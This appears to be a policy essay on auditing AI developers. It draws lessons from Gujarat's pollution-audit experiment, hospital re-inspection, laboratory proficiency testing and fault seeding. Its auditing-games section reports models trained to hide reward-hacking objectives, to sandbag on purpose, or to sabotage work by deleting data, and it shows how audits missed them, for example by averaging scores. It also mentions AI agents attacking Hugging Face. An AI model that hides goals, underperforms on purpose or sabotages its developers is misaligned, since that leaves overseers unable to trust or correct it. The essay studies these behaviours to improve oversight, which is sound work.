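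A check before release can also miss risks. GPT-4's testers reportedly needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities, about twice as long as the framework allows. A review timed for the public launch could also come too late for experimental models like those behind the Hugging Face attack. The state laws may deal with such models better. California and Illinois require large developers to send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, by default every three months, although the developers write the summaries themselves.

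### Too few auditors, too much cost, too many secrets

The shortage of qualified auditors is the best argument against making audits compulsory now. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Giving all six signatories of the accord the same coverage would take 36, which is few for an accounting firm but perhaps a large share of the people who could do the work well. If every company has to hire auditors by the same date, some will hire people who cannot recognise a bad safety test.

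Waiting does not solve this by itself, because firms train auditors when they expect customers, and California removed a source of customers when it dropped its audits. Illinois set a firm date about a year and a half ahead, which is a reasonable compromise. The 2030 date in the July version of SB 53 was harder to justify because AI developers release new models every few months. Even a yearly audit will often describe models that the company has already replaced.

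Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. California's rules for large developers apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, which is only a guess, that would be less than 1% of the smallest covered company's annual revenue. Desai warns that expensive audits would shut out smaller firms, but legislators can exempt them, as California did. Delay may be a bigger problem, if a company holds back a useful model until the auditor has finished. None of the state audits would cause such a delay, because auditors would review each company once a year and would not have to approve each release.

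Developers are right that they have secrets worth protecting, but the bills addressed most of this concern by letting auditors see more than the public. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have read the unredacted material, the public would have read a redacted report, and the Attorney General could have compared the two. That comparison would have discouraged developers from citing trade secrets to hide embarrassing findings.

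Supporters of mandatory audits reply that a developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own work, and that other people carry much of the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's research. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that AI developers make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". He wants legal liability and regulation rather than voluntary promises.

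Compulsory audits would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. Under all these audit schemes, from SB 1047 to the accord, the developer hires the auditor, who may want the contract renewed. Legislators could have had the state assign auditors or pay them from a fee on developers. Instead, they relied mainly on rules and penalties, and later, in California and New York, they included no safeguard against the conflict.

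## Methods for testing the competence of developers and auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment involved factories rather than AI developers, and the auditors' job was to measure pollution.

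### Auditors who worked for the factory

Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

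The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Nothing changed at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more. Late that year, the engineers also re-checked some of the 240 unchanged factories, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked.

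When factories chose their auditors, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For suspended particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, but re-checks found 59% over it. Auditors most often reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | Re-checks just under the limit |
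|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the ones that had hired them. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it.

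About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with assigned auditors than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong, reports a 28% reduction.

Gujarat's old system used third-party auditors, but it was probably about as unreliable as self-certification. The experiment did not include a group of self-reporting factories for comparison, but the auditors supplied readings about as favorable to factory owners as any the owners could have invented.

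Because the researchers changed everything at once, their results don't show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business despite the re-checks. A factory could also bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. The findings may not carry over to AI, where it is often harder for a second team to repeat a measurement than to resample a chimney. That makes a lenient auditor harder to catch, which seems a reason to worry more about who pays the auditor. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that prevents auditors and officials from choosing who audits whom.

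### Blind re-inspection

The engineers' return visits were a form of re-inspection, which a regulator can use to test developers as well as auditors. The regulator picks a random sample of items the developer has already checked, has a second team check them without seeing the first results, and compares the findings.

Because both teams examine the same items, the regulator can also estimate how many defects both teams missed, which the FAA could not do by alternating weeks with Boeing. Suppose the developer's team finds 20 defects in a batch of aircraft, the regulator's team finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer's team found 10 of the regulator's 15, or two thirds. If its 20 defects are also two thirds of the total, there are 30 defects. Together the teams have found 25 different defects, so about five remain. This estimate will be too low if some defects are hard for both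 teams to see, such as missing bolts behind a cabin lining.

Repeat inspections of American hospitals have found many problems that the first inspectors missed. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, has long relied on private accreditors to inspect hospitals, and has had state inspectors revisit a sample. GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, covers 500 hospitals that the main accreditor had approved. State inspectors found that 157 of them (31%) fell short of Medicare's requirements, and the accreditor had missed most of those. Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* reports that the disparity between the serious problems found by accreditors and those found by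 government inspectors within 60 days was 46% in the 2016 fiscal year, up from 38% and 39% in earlier years.

The gap between visits is the main weakness. A hospital can get worse or fix problems within 60 days, so officials had to judge whether each fault had probably existed when the accreditor visited. Software makes this easier because a regulator can keep a copy of the exact version the developer tested and examine it months later.

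CMS tried to avoid the delay by replacing the second inspection with observers who accompanied the accreditors and scored their skill, knowledge and performance. It carried out 30 such observations in the 2019 fiscal year and paused the pilot that August. Watching inspectors at work is a reasonable way to judge their skill, but it reveals little about how careful they are when nobody is watching. The observer may well also overlook the same things as the inspector.

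### Proficiency testing

Proficiency testing uses samples whose answers the examiner already knows, so it can show which of two disagreeing inspectors is wrong, or whether both are. In the United States, an approved programme sends clinical laboratories samples to analyse, usually three times a year, and the laboratories report their results for grading, as CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) explains. Each round has at least five samples, and Washington State Department of Health's *Medical Test Sites* gives a pass mark of 80% for most specialties, so a laboratory can get one in five wrong and still pass.

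Five samples make a short exam, so a laboratory that gets only 70% of samples right would still pass a round about 53% of the time. Repeating the test helps a good deal. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a laboratory's performance is "unsuccessful" if it fails two rounds in a row or two out of three. The 70% laboratory has about a 46% chance of doing that within a year, compared with less than 1% for a laboratory that gets 95% right. A laboratory can't avoid failing by skipping a round, because it then scores zero.

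Regulators could test safety engineers on problems whose answers are already known. An aviation authority could ask a manufacturer's inspectors to examine an aircraft with a dozen known defects and see how many they find. An authority hiring assessors for driverless cars could give each candidate a disguised safety case from an old project, containing an error that later caused a crash, and see who finds the error.

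Proficiency tests are less reliable because people usually know when they are taking one. A laboratory can give the test samples to its best technician, or send them to a better laboratory and copy the answers, which American rules forbid. Disguising the samples as ordinary work would help. The examiner also has to know the right answer, so these tests are better at finding known types of mistake than new ones.

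### Fault seeding

A regulator can also test a developer's testers through fault seeding, in which someone plants known faults in the developer's product. The testers look for faults without knowing which are planted, and the share of planted faults they find indicates how thorough they are.

Suppose the testers find 40 of 50 planted faults (80%) and 12 real ones. If they have also found 80% of the real faults, there are 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total, and three remain undiscovered.

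The estimate holds only if planted and real faults are equally easy to find. If the testers find only 40% of real faults, half the rate for planted ones, the 12 they found imply a total of 30, with 18 remaining. The estimate can also be wrong by chance. Even if both kinds are equally easy to find, testers facing 18 real faults would find 12 or fewer about 13% of the time, so the regulator can't rule out that six remain.

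Anthropic has used planted faults to test an AI agent that searches other models for worrying behaviour. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that the agent found seven of ten implanted behaviours, though a person had to read through its many suspicious transcripts. Anthropic cautions that artificial behaviours may not resemble real ones. The agent may therefore catch much more or much less than 70% of the flaws that arise by accident.

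Planted coding errors would have revealed little about MCAS, because its code met its requirements. To test whether reviewers catch mistakes in the requirements or the assumptions behind them, a regulator would have to plant faults earlier in development, for example by putting an unreasonable assumption about pilots into a draft hazard assessment and seeing whether a reviewer objects. Somebody also has to keep a reliable list of the planted faults and remove every one before the product ships.

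### Recorded predictions

A developer that understands its product should be able to predict how it will behave. A regulator can have the developer write down its expected failure rates before release, keep a dated copy, and compare them with the actual rates.

Suppose a company predicts that its cars will have two minor collisions per million miles, or about ten over the next five million miles. If they have 20, either the company was very unlucky or its prediction was wrong, because a true rate of two per million would produce 20 or more only about once in 300 times. Waymo could have made such a prediction when it updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses in Austin, and the school district's bus cameras would soon have provided the data to check it.

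If a regulator penalizes only overoptimistic predictions, companies will learn to make pessimistic ones. For yes-or-no events, such as whether a model will pass a certain test, the regulator can avoid this by setting the penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. A company that believes the chance is *q* but states *p* then has an expected penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the company minimizes its expected penalty by stating what it believes.

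A regulator can score some predictions before anyone is at risk. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds could have been tested with only a simulator and some airline crews. Predictions about deaths are much less useful, because checking one may take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A regulator can score predictions about more common events instead, but a company that predicts minor collisions well may still be wrong about fatal crashes. If the software is updated before a prediction is checked, the company can also reasonably say that the prediction applied to the previous version.

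### Confidential interviews

All these methods test whether people can find faults. To learn whether people feel free to report those faults, a regulator has to talk to them. Brundage and colleagues list the apparent trustworthiness of a company's senior leaders among the unreliable signals that outsiders currently rely on, and junior staff are often better placed than those leaders to know what happens when someone reports a problem.

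An interviewer should choose staff at random from every level, include some who have left, and meet them without managers or company lawyers. Specific questions work better than general ones. Almost any employee will agree that safety matters, but an engineer asked to describe the last time someone tried to delay a release must give an example or admit there isn't one. The interviewer can then check the answer against the company's records. At Boeing, even a few such interviews would probably have revealed the undue pressure that many authorised representatives felt.

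Legal protections usually cover the channel through which an employee reports a problem, but *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) points out that the regulator's next actions can still reveal who reported it. If only three engineers knew about a failed test, and inspectors arrive a week later asking for its results, the company can narrow the source to those three.

Regulators could make it harder to tell whether a tip led to an audit by sometimes ignoring tips and choosing audits at random. But *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* finds that this protects informants only if the regulator chooses almost at random starting with the first audit, which wastes most of the information in the tips.

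Randomness works better in a survey, where the regulator wants a total and doesn't need individual answers. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. If 300 out of 500 employees answer "yes" when asked whether they have felt pressure to approve something unsafe, about 250 of them did so because the coin landed tails. The other 50 come from about 250 truthful answers, so roughly 20% of staff have felt such pressure. A "yes" doesn't prove that the employee who gave it has felt pressure, because it could have come from the coin.

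Interviews are least effective when everyone is honestly mistaken. For example, the Boeing engineer who thought repeated MCAS activation was safe would have sincerely told an interviewer so.

### Auditing games

AI researchers have combined proficiency testing and fault seeding in auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Researchers led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to accept 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, and the researchers trained it not to disclose this.

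*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions through an API, as a paying customer would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data.

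One team's failure is weak evidence about API access, since a better team might have needed less access to succeed. To get more attempts, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time and often lost because it fixed on an early hunch. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. The agents could search the training data and use tools for examining the model's internal workings, and Anthropic found that both were key to winning. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes another tool, which compares the scores that a model gives to possible next words before and after extra training. On a public copy of Marks's model, the tool found words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs.

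Auditors did much worse when they also had to avoid false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners built five models. Two deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and three were honest. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals. They classified only one model correctly and accused all three honest models of deliberately underperforming, partly because the team that built the models had added harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

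With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, the auditors classified two out of five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Retraining was still useful because a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability. A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be may therefore not need to detect underperformance, provided the developer lets the regulator retrain the model. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained on purpose to underperform may be harder to detect than ones that learn to do so by accident, and that their method of hiding abilities may also make those abilities easier to restore.

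Anthropic's own auditors have done better on an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave five models a lighter version of the company's usual pre-release audit. Three of the models would sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five models correctly.

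The automated auditor's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had found clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intentions, but lost it by averaging scores over thousands of conversations. The researcher recovered this evidence by reading the worst conversations. An outsider who saw only Anthropic's summary scores would have passed two saboteurs. Anthropic also designed, took and graded this test itself. The test would be more convincing if a regulator supplied the models and some of those models hid what they were doing.

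*AuditBench* shows how much an audit's result depends on the examiner. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. An AI investigator got ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best extra tool. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models whose training made the behaviour easiest to detect and 22.2% of the time on those whose training made it hardest.

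Such a range would make the fault-seeding estimate unreliable. If an auditor had found 12 real flaws, the easier models' rate would imply a total of about 23 and the harder models' rate about 54. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that arise more diffusely, in which case even 54 could be too low.

These games gave different results on how much inside access helps. In *AuditBench*, tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best tools for prompting it, the reverse of what Marks's game might suggest. Goyal and colleagues offer a likely explanation, that the value of inside access depends on what the auditor is looking for. They trained small programs to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals each could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had.

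The programs benefited more from extra questions and computing power than from deeper access to a model's internals when measuring whether the model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for another. Seeing one internal layer provided most of the benefit for detecting lies by large language models. A developer with good reasons to withhold a model's internals could therefore sometimes let auditors ask more questions instead, but it shouldn't decide for itself when that is enough.

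### Staff, access and power

A regulator needs skilled people to run any of these tests, since planting a convincing fault takes about as much expertise as finding one, but it doesn't have to employ them all. The engineers Gujarat borrowed knew how to measure pollution, and they had no clients to please because their colleges never audited the factories in the experiment. People with both the expertise and the independence are harder to find in AI.

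Investigators need legal powers as well as skill. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public. California's SB 53 did not require a report of the attack, because its definition of a critical incident is too narrow to cover it. With the access those researchers had, even highly skilled investigators could not have run most of the tests described here. A regulator would need the right to choose its own questions, retrain models, interview staff in private and arrive without notice.

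Finally, failing a test must have consequences for the developer. A laboratory that fails three proficiency rounds in a row, or three out of five, goes to CMS for enforcement, and it may have to stop offering the medical test concerned, according to State of Tennessee's *Proficiency Testing (PT)*. This penalty is sensible because it fits the failure. Officials who can only close a whole laboratory will hesitate to do so, and a regulator that can only ban an AI model outright may hesitate too. CMS could measure how much the hospital accreditor missed, but GAO judged that CMS needed more authority to oversee hospital safety properly.

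Power over auditors also needs limits. India's national Environment Audit Rules, which took effect on 29 August 2025 (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*), also assign auditors at random. But if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, subject to written reasons and a senior official's approval. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes the audit merely advisory, and that the rules don't require anyone to publish it. An officer could therefore overrule an accurate auditor without the public being able to compare their reports.

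In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about a tenth of the factories. It kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the pollution limit, and those factories cut their pollution most once auditors began reporting honestly.
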